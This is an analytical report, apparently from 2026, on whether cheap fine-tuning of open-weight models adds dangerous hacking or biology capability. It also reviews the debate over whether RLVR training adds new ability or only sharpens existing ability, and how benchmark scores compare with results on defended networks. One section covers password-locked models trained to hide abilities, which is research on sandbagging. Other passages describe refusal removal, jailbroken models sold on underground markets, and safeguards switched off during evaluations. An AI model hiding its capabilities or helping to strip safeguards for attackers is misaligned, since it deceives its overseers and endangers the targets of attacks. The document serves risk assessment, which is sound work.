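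Real experimental results could in principle serve as the check, but fresh ones are scarce. OpenAI's recent Bio-Probe test asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a given hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). That is enough for an exploratory test but far too few for a training run that needs feedback on hundreds of attempts.

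Computers can score some biological predictions immediately if scientists already have the data, and OpenAI now tests models on computational biology this way. Specialised models that learn directly from genetic or protein sequences need no verifier. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes an independent test of one of these, Evo 2, which was fine-tuned on viral sequences of the kind that developers often leave out of training as a precaution. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) likewise found that leaving out such data works for protein models, but that fine-tuning may undo the effect. Both results concern prediction on a computer, and neither is evidence that training could replace the experience needed in a laboratory.

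### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) now recommends treating such fine-tuning tests as necessary before any open-weight release. Developers have only partly followed OpenAI's example.

The AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the altered models provided no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. This agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, but Thinking Machines describes only removing refusals. It does not describe training the models to be more skilled, which is the part of the gpt-oss study that most needs repeating.

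Meta released Code World Model, a model for writing and analysing programs, after concluding that it added no serious risk beyond what was already available. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) did not include malicious fine-tuning, which the company intends to add in future. OpenAI did not repeat its malicious fine-tuning for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of content-classification models fine-tuned from gpt-oss. It reasoned that the earlier estimate still applied because it had added no biology or security data.

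Removing refusals therefore added little dangerous capability across the developers' tests. Later evidence on training for skill comes mostly from studies other than release tests, such as the work on Qwen 3.5, and suggests larger gains than OpenAI found.

Starting models have also improved, and a year of general progress seems to have helped attackers more than OpenAI's training of gpt-oss specifically for hacking. After that training, gpt-oss failed to complete even an easy network without help. In 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, tested Kimi K3 and did not report any fine-tuning. The attack on their simulated company network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The network had no defenders and differed from the five that OpenAI used, so the scores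 are not directly comparable.

On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

OpenAI's main point of comparison, o3, is also out of date. A score below o3 was reassuring in 2025 because o3 was below High capability, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Open-weight models have also grown. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that two American companies released models of 501 billion and 816 billion parameters within two days in October 2026, both several times the size of gpt-oss.

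The gpt-oss result is a poor guide to what training would do for models like these, because gpt-oss had no unaided successes on OpenAI's simulated networks for a verifier to reward. If Kimi K3 succeeds on one attempt in ten, about 57% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, so the cold-start problem would be much milder. Training would still take a lot of compute. Each attempt in the institutes' test could use up to 100 million tokens, so a group of eight could use 800 million, and the model is too large to fit on one GPU.

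## Does the training add ability or bring out what was there?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can give a model new abilities or only sharpens the ones it has. If it only sharpens, the starting model could already find every solution the trained model finds, and training makes those solutions more frequent. At small compute budgets the evidence favours sharpening, with long multi-step tasks as the most likely exception. An attacker who uses little compute to train a model on its own attempts therefore mostly gets abilities that the developer had already given it.

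### What each view predicts

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if it adds a problem to that set, and improves efficiency if it makes the model succeed more often on a problem already in the set, so one training run can do both.

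Researchers compare pass@k at a large but practical k, usually between 64 and about 2,000. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct answer.

| Comparison | If training only sharpens | If training adds ability |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k at large k | The starting model catches up or overtakes | The trained model stays ahead |
| Tasks the starting model never solved | Almost all stay unsolved | The trained model solves some |
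| Task families left out of training | Gains appear only where the starting model sometimes succeeded | The trained model also solves tasks that were out of reach |

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls

Suppose a test has ten tasks. The starting model solves each of eight tasks on 5% of attempts and never solves the other two, so its pass@1 is 4%. For each of the eight, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, so the model's pass@100 is about 80%.

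Training then raises the success rate to 50% on six of the eight tasks by reinforcing an approach that works for those six, and the model stops trying the approach that the other two need. Pass@1 rises to 30% and pass@100 falls to 60%. If training had instead raised all eight tasks to 50%, pass@1 would be 40% and pass@100 would still be about 80%.

An attacker who can try 100 times on a private copy is better off with the starting model, which will probably solve eight tasks, compared with six for the trained model. But an attacker who gets one try at each of ten live systems could expect 0.4 successes from the starting model and three from the trained one, so sharpening alone makes the model more than seven times as useful to that attacker.

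### Abilities hidden on purpose

Before the dispute over RLVR began, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler case in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, in which they knew the ability was there. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

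On tasks that needed long answers, such as writing programs, a single good worked example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on problems from one subject usually restored performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with only a pass-or-fail signal. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at the subject that there were almost no correct answers to reinforce. This kind of training can therefore fail to recover an ability that is present in the weights.

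These experiments show that light training can bring out a lot of ability, but they may make this look easier than it is. The researchers had added the lock by fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes. When they trained small models with the lock from the beginning, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. An ability that nobody deliberately hid may also be harder to bring out, since the locked models had been specially trained to do the tasks well.

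The following year, OpenAI created a natural version of the experiment when it removed gpt-oss's refusals on biology questions. It was harder to determine whether gains in skill, with no refusals or passwords involved, also come from ability the model already has.

### The case for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared starting models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when both had only a few attempts, but as the number of attempts grew, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them.

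In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model solved nearly three times as many problems on the first attempt (pass@1) as it had before, but about 43 fewer when given 256 attempts (pass@256). Stopping after the first third of the training would have kept more than four-fifths of the gain in pass@1, with less than a sixth of the loss in pass@256.

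A trained model could stop solving some problems and start solving others, so it also matters which problems each model solved. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, a starting model solved 23 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

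A model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem will sometimes guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the starting model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because each program had to pass a series of tests.

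They also argue that the starting model could have written the trained model's solutions, because it gave those solutions a high probability. They checked this on only two problems, so the counts of solved problems are better evidence.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied where the amplified behaviour comes from by training small models from scratch, so that they knew everything the models had learned from. The training data included three collections of solved mathematics problems, each in a recognisable format. Two used program code and one used ordinary language. During reinforcement learning, a 150-million-parameter model soon wrote nearly all its answers in one of these formats, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end.

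Reinforcement learning usually settled on the format that had given the most accurate answers. One model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in a more accurate one, and training moved it to the more accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the less accurate format in the pretraining data, training settled on that format instead and produced a worse model. The results of the same reinforcement learning can therefore depend on the developer's earlier choice of pretraining data.

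In a more recent experiment, changing a small share of the starting model's tokens produced most of the gain from training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the starting model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the starting model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised it to 13.2%.

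With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the starting model's greater variety was still useful. But the trained model had learned to make better choices at the few points where the two models disagreed. Training did more than make the model's most likely answers even more likely, because Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that does only that, and it gave no consistent gain on these problems.

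### The case for new ability

Those who think training adds ability reply that most of these experiments used short training runs on familiar subjects. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning took a model beyond its starting abilities, especially on puzzles where it had been weak.

A separate test of the same model in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) gives mixed support. In one type of puzzle, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The starting model solved 14% of these puzzles on the first attempt and the ProRL model solved all of them, but the starting model solved every one within 64 attempts. On a harder version, pass@1 rose from 12% to 96%, and the starting model needed up to 2,048 attempts per puzzle to solve them all. By Zhai and colleagues' definition, these are very large gains in efficiency.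 On another version, which the paper lists as a case of expansion, pass@2 rose from zero to 98%. The paper also lists puzzles on which the ProRL model's range shrank.

*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a clearer case of new ability. The starting model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but after a period of partial credit it reached a near-perfect score. The puzzles used a programming language that the researchers invented, so the model could not have already seen solutions.

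That result takes more compute than a small budget allows. After the partial-credit stage, the model spent about 450 training steps with a success rate below 1%. At the study's usual 768 attempts per step, that is roughly 346,000 attempts before the breakthrough. If a hacking agent needed one GPU-minute per attempt, that many attempts would take about 5,800 GPU-hours, and eight GPU-hours would not cover even one step.

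The new skill also had limits. In related experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and combinations of what they had practised, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, where accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

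### Combining known skills

Much of the argument is now about whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that it can, and that the combination is a new skill. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model that had learned simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols solved problems that the starting model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved the model at first, then stopped helping. That difference matters here because many of the hacking models trained on small budgets rely on imitation alone.

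Other experiments found that models need some prior exposure to combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five algebra problems if it had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, training on the longer chains achieved nothing, although the model could do each part separately. *OMEGA* likewise found that models usually failed to combine two skills after practising each alone. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that training on the number puzzle Countdown carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solutions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult.

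*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the model's original training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were just beyond what it could reliably do. Invented puzzles can meet both conditions, but original training covers the material in standard mathematics and programming tests too heavily to meet the first, which would explain what Yue and colleagues saw.

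Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, so it completes the whole attack on about one attempt in 27,000. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds on 12% of attempts. The model could already do every step before training, but an attacker limited to 100 attempts would almost certainly have failed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR produces new abilities in much this way, by making a model more reliable at the parts of a problem until it can complete the whole.

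### Agents that work over many rounds

Hacking agents act in many rounds, so experiments on other agents are more relevant than experiments on single-answer mathematics. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. The hardest questions required two searches, with the second depending on what the first had found. Given 64 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the starting model had missed and missed one that it had solved.

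These numbers are too small to prove their claim that training expands what an agent can do. On 100 problems in mathematics, a subject left out of the training, the trained model solved three that the original model had not and failed three that it had solved, which gives an idea of how much such counts vary by chance. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to establish that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 64 more often than not.

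The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training questions solved 73 of the hard test questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved all but one of those and nine others.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained models kept their lead over untrained ones as both were allowed more attempts on four kinds of task, including programming and database queries. But the lead depended on how many rounds each attempt could last. When a 4-billion-parameter model had eight attempts at each programming task, training raised its success rate from 48.3% to 59.0% with ten rounds per attempt, but lowered it from 34.0% to 29.2% with a quarter as many rounds.

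Training mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, and most of its individual decisions did not improve. When Zhu and colleagues put the trained and starting models in the same programming situation, the trained model chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time. After they inserted a mistake, it chose the better action 67.3% of the time and finished the task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

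That would be valuable in hacking, where many approaches lead nowhere. It would help less against a system that locks the agent out or raises an alarm after the first mistake. None of the four tasks involved hacking, so it remains untested whether hacking agents improve in the same way.

### The starting model as a ceiling

The dispute was still open in late 2026, but it matters less for small budgets than for large ones. The clearest example of new ability took hundreds of thousands of attempts, and long runs generally use a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues report that training a 14-billion-parameter model until its mathematics scores stopped rising took about 8,000 GPU-hours, a thousand times the Princeton budget. A short run can make occasional successes more frequent, but it leaves little time to discover solutions the model has never produced.

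If that is right, a model's pass@k at large k is a rough upper limit on the pass@1 it can reach by training on its own attempts with a small amount of compute. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the starting model's pass@256 was 59 percentage points above its pass@1. After 450 training steps the gap was 36 points, partly because pass@1 had risen and partly because pass@256 had fallen. Further training of that model would therefore have less room to improve it. Developers now do much of this training before they release a model, so an attacker's additional run should add less with each better-trained release. The small gain in gpt-oss fits this pattern, although the limited practice tasks used to train it could also explain the result.

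The limit on what fine-tuning can achieve rises with each model release, because a stronger model occasionally solves harder tasks and the verifier can reward those successes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning reliably expanded what a model could do only when its size and original training had given it enough latent ability. The gain from low-compute fine-tuning may therefore shrink on today's tests and reappear on harder ones. In both cases, most of the finished model's skill comes from the developer's training.

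Training a model to imitate a stronger one can give it abilities it lacked. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts they tested. Most of the large gains in hacking from small compute budgets also involved a teacher model. If the teacher is an open-weight model, the attacker could use it directly, so imitation mainly makes the ability cheaper to run. Imitating a closed model is more worrying because it could move an ability into weights that nobody can withdraw.

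A model may also lack knowledge that practice cannot supply. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests adding the missing basic skills through further training on suitable material before reinforcement learning. An attacker would then have to find that material and pay for another stage of training.

### What would count against the ceiling

The best evidence that training adds ability would be a small model that, after a few GPU-hours of training on its own attempts, solved hacking tasks its starting model could not solve in thousands of tries. Both models would have to use the same scaffold, and the training could not involve a teacher. About 3,000 straight failures are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a model's success rate on a task is below 0.1%. At the Princeton agent's cost of about 3 cents per attempt, 3,000 attempts would cost about $90 per task. The hacking studies so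 far made at most a few dozen attempts per task, so they cannot show whether training added a new ability or made a rare success more common.

Success on kinds of weakness left out of training would also be evidence of added ability, provided the starting model almost never succeeded on them. Normann and colleagues' trained model usually failed on the one kind they withheld, which suggests that training did not add ability, but they tested that kind in only one scenario.

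The prediction that gains will shrink needs a different test. Researchers could give several generations of open-weight models the same small training run and measure how much each improves on tasks that none of them had mastered. If later models improved as much as earlier ones, better training by developers would not be reducing what an attacker can gain. Qwen 3.5's score on real software flaws nearly doubled after training, which shows that a recent model can still improve a great deal, but that run used a teacher and 256 GPUs.

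## Do higher test scores mean more danger?

A better hacking score means more danger only if the skill works on real targets and attackers couldn't easily have got it another way. Scores on hacking exercises tend to rise with real ability, but they overstate how well an agent would do against a defended network. Most attackers also have easier ways to improve their results than training a model. Attackers known to use AI have mostly relied on ready-made models and better scaffolds. There is no confirmed case of criminals training a model on verifier feedback, although such training would be hard to detect.

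### What an exercise leaves out

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* points out that in a typical CTF challenge, the organisers have already chosen the target, a flaw certainly exists and no defences are active. An intruder attacking a real system can't count on any of these conditions.

A real machine may have no weakness that an agent could use. The small model from Normann and colleagues succeeded in 93% of its attempts, but every one of their machines was vulnerable by design. If only one machine in 20 were vulnerable, a model with the same skill would take over about 4.7% of machines, compared with 2% for the untrained version. Training would still more than double the number of break-ins, but most of the computing would be used on machines where no attempt could have worked.

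Success can also be harder to recognise. An agent can easily check whether it has full control of a machine, but no flag confirms that it has found a company's most valuable data. Defenders can set up decoys that look like success.

Real attacks usually involve many steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network built to test agents on a 32-step attack. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and copy data from a protected database. An agent that has a 93% chance of completing each step, and cannot recover from a failure, completes all 32 in about one attempt in ten. To succeed half the time, it needs about a 98% chance per step.

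Training on one kind of step therefore helps a lot only if that step is the bottleneck. Suppose an agent completes the rest of an attack 10% of the time but must also take full control of one machine. Raising its success rate at that step from 41% to 93%, as Normann and colleagues did, would raise its overall success rate from about 4% to 9%. If the agent almost never gets into the network, the same training adds almost nothing to its overall success rate. According to the survey, success on individual steps does not reliably predict success on a whole attack.

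### How far scores fall on more realistic tests

Several results from 2026 compare easier tests with more realistic ones. *CTFusion* (2026) entered agents in live competitions with unreleased challenges. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's scores for that model on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The AI security company Irregular tested the same model on short tasks and on real software and hardware (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an hour to attack each of eight simulated networks (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026).

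| Model | Easier test | More realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Several models and scaffolds | NYU CTF: about twice the live success rate | Live competitions |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench: 100% | Same test with recent flaws: 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Short tasks: 20 of 22 solved at least once | Real systems: 63% of easy, 30% of medium, 39% of hard and no elite challenges |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cybench: 93% | Eight simulated networks: 41% of flags |

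Part of the drop comes from material the models could have seen or looked up. *CTFusion* reports that an agent with a web search tool often found published solutions to the NYU challenges and sometimes copied the flag from them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had the same problem on Dante, a commercial practice network with 27 flags. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 19 in one run, but it had read published solutions, and the team could verify only 14 as legitimate.

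Agents also find flags through shortcuts that would not exist outside the benchmark. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* classed a median of 62% of the flags recovered on Cybench as genuine solutions across six models. Agents reached the exploitation stage in 42% of shortcut solutions, compared with 89% of genuine ones.

The rest of the drop reflects harder work and tighter limits, so no fixed ratio converts an exercise score into a real-system score. High exercise scores can still be informative, despite the drop in the table. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra well ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks, longer scenarios and real systems. On the easy real-system challenges, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra.

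The same two models differed even more on a hard simulated network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got through in every completed run. AISI had reported the first model to complete The Last Ones only eight months earlier.

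Live systems also provide evidence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a team of AI agents that tested the security of a university network with 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. Normann and colleagues cite Mozilla, which fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, mostly because AI agents had found them. Mozilla's developers have advantages that an intruder lacks, but the flaws were real, not planted.

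A new general model tends to get better at planning, programming and recovering from errors all at once, so one that scores higher on exercises usually does better on realistic targets too. This inference is less reliable for a model fine-tuned on exercises, because a small training run can raise the exercise score without improving the other skills an attack requires.

The fine-tuning studies give mixed evidence on how well skills carry over beyond training. Kong and colleagues' model improved on simulated break-ins, but Normann and colleagues' model usually failed on the family of weaknesses missing from its training. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, they took failure on simulated networks as strong evidence that a model lacks key skills, but did not take success as proof that it is highly dangerous. A fine-tuned model's success on familiar exercises should be interpreted even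 more cautiously.

### When somebody fights back

Exercise networks usually don't react when the agent attacks them. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI was more cautious about its ability to attack better-protected ones.

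Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added one or more defending agents, which watched the network, changed its settings and blocked suspicious activity while Claude Opus 4.6 attacked. On a network of six machines, the attacker captured all six flags when nobody defended, four when an agent guarded one web server, and none when agents secured every machine. On a network of 30 machines, guarding one barely mattered. The attacker captured 20 flags when nobody defended, between 18 and 21 when one machine was guarded, and none when all 30 were secured.

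Those zeros exaggerate what defence can do. The defending agents had administrator access to every machine, and on the larger network they blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers, which wouldn't work for a business that needs its website online. The researchers' company, Alias Robotics, makes one of the defending models. A more elaborate exercise based on a company network is probably a better guide. In it, a defender with a 30-minute head start reduced the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attack by a factor of three.

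Training on flags does nothing to prepare a model for defenders who detect and respond to attacks. An agent that sets off 50 alarms before finding the flag gets the same reward as one that finds it quietly. Training also requires repeatable attempts, so the agent is never locked out for good. Gains from such training should carry over best to systems where nobody reads the alerts, and least to well-monitored ones.

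However, many real systems are neglected, and automated defence isn't ready to cover them. For this reason, David Chismon, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### What else an attacker could do

Even a skill that works on real targets adds little danger if the attacker could have got it more easily elsewhere. Instead of training a model, an attacker can improve the scaffold, use more compute on each attack, switch to a newer open-weight model or access a stronger model through its provider.

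A better scaffold often gives gains as large as training does, and real attackers seem to know this. Anthropic has traditionally recognised the most dangerous users of its models by the techniques they ask for. It now expects the scaffold to become the distinguishing feature, because a scaffold lets an attacker link the stages of an attack without human help. Its clearest example is an espionage campaign from November 2025, which got the maximum risk score of 100 though it used an unremarkable number of techniques.

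More computing at run time can also make up for missing fine-tuning. On Normann and colleagues' 12 scenarios, DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model without this fine-tuning, succeeded in 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60. Their fine-tuned model reached about the same rate as the latter in 20 rounds, so in this comparison fine-tuning mainly reduced the number of rounds needed. Starting over is less dependable than continuing, because some targets allow only one try and Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need hundreds of attempts on professional challenges.

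Switching to a much better model works, but size alone isn't enough. On the same scenarios, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 succeeded in at most 51.7% of runs, far less often than the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter version. Two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, did well without any hacking training from the team.

The most capable option is a model that runs on its provider's servers. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of AISI's tests on Zero Energy, and that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Normann and colleagues paid more than twice as much to train a small model for one step of an attack.

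An ordinary customer would not get the same result, because AISI had the safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky and monitors them more closely. These measures make hosted models less reliable for criminals, but some requests still get through, and attackers also buy access from illegal resellers.

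Fine-tuning is therefore most attractive to someone who wants many fast, cheap attempts at one familiar kind of task and can't or won't use a larger model. For anyone else, one of the alternatives is usually better.

### The falling cost of capability

The advantage of training a cheap specialist model also shrinks over time. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a hard science test. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

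The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price falls 75-fold per year at first and 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down.

Claude Opus 4.7 costs 83 times as much per success as Normann and colleagues' fine-tuned model. If the cost of hacking followed the average trend, general models would close that gap in about 21 months. The fine-tuned model's advantage over its teacher, which costs only 2.2 times as much per success, would disappear in about four months. An attacker could regain the advantage by fine-tuning a newer small model, but would have to pay for training and testing each time.

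These calculations are rough because none of Epoch AI's benchmarks involves hacking. The price of doing well on tests of knowledge and reasoning may also fall faster than the price of carrying out attacks that take hours and need many tools.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that the threat from open-weight models is smaller than it looks because the best closed models are becoming both smarter and cheaper to run. This makes sense for ordinary customers, who can choose whichever model is cheapest, but it is less convincing for criminals, who may choose an open-weight model because it doesn't refuse requests or report them to anyone.

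Falling costs also make AI more dangerous in general, even as they reduce what fine-tuning adds. If costs fall 13-fold per year, the $50 attack on Zero Energy would cost about $4 a year later, so an attacker can get much of the benefit of specialised training just by waiting.

### Why a small specialist could still matter

Most break-ins don't need a new kind of attack, so a model with narrow skills could still do a lot of damage by reliably exploiting common mistakes. Normann and colleagues' 12 scenarios cover weaknesses that security professionals routinely look for on a newly compromised machine, and two professional testers judged the selection representative.

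Such a model is also extremely cheap to use, at about a fifth of a cent per success on machines known to be vulnerable. If only one machine in 100 had a suitable weakness, and failed attempts cost several times as much as successful ones, a success would still cost around a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try every machine within reach.

The model runs on a home graphics card, so no provider can refuse a request, notice a pattern of attacks or close an account. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic's records of misuse cover only Anthropic's own models and so miss anyone who deliberately uses open ones. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that the big companies' guardrails won't work in the long term, partly because people can run small open models on their own computers.

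Copying may be the most important factor in how dangerous a fine-tuned model is. Training one takes some expertise, but using it takes much less, so one skilled person could supply thousands of others. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces, where criminals could sell such a model, already offer jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services.

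### Why general models weaken the case

Most of these advantages come from open weights and would exist without the fine-tuning. Anyone can copy Gemma 4 31B, keep it forever and run it unmonitored on the same home graphics card. The fine-tuned model costs about a cent less per success than Gemma, which is too little to matter to a ransomware gang. Its 93% success rate, against Gemma's 81%, matters more, but the gang could also get that by renting a server to run DeepSeek V4 Flash.

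The specialist also covers only a small part of an attack. Someone else has to get the user account that Normann and colleagues' model starts from, move on to other machines and find something worth stealing. A general model could do those jobs and call on the specialist when needed, but a model good enough to run the rest of the attack can probably handle the usual mistakes itself.

Small specialised models have done badly at running longer attacks alone. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested alias2-mini, their company's small security model. It captured none of the 164 flags on the eight simulated networks, where Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67. On Dante it found one flag in nearly eight hours. The model often defended well, because securing a known machine is more routine than breaking into an unknown network.

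The case that higher scores don't mean more danger is at present stronger for tasks that freely available general models already do well. Fine-tuning adds more where general models do poorly and a verifier is cheap to run. Getting malware past a particular antivirus product may be one such task. Avery's work on evading Microsoft Defender shows that one specialist can train a model to do this on a small budget. A better general model might not help as much with this task, because the trainer needs feedback from the specific product.

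### What attackers have done so far

The best public records of misuse come from companies that can see how people use their models. Anthropic's first year of threat intelligence covers 832 accounts, according to Mishcon de Reya. Of these, 67.3% used AI to write malware, and 6.5% used it to help them move through networks they had already broken into. One state-sponsored group connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to outside tools and turned it into an autonomous attack platform. Anthropic had trained and hosted the model, and the group built the system around it.

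In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin, its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are scaffolds that security professionals originally built to test their own defences. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

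The agents exploited no new weaknesses and used tools that ordinary attackers already had. The NCSC still described the frameworks as an uplift in capability, because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run on many targets. An agent can learn this way without any training of its weights, by keeping a record of what failed. The activity was easy to detect, and basic security practices would have prevented nearly all of it, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

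AI had also made flaws much easier to find. In early November, the NCSC said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The rise reported three weeks later involved familiar weaknesses, so it does not contradict this observation.

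None of these accounts gives a confirmed case of criminals training a model on verifier feedback. The "custom models" that Axios mentions might be an example, but sellers use such labels loosely. A product with a new name may be an existing model with different instructions. A jailbroken model still has its original weights, and the seller has only found prompts that get around its refusals. An uncensored model has been trained further, but only to stop it refusing, and Wallace and colleagues note that people have published many of these. Even a model trained on hacking texts hasn't necessarily been trained on tasks that can be checked automatically.

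Investigators would need the model's weights or the seller's training records to confirm a real case. They could then compare the seller's model with the one it came from, on tasks that neither refuses. A higher success rate would show that the seller had added skill, but only the records could show whether the training used a verifier.

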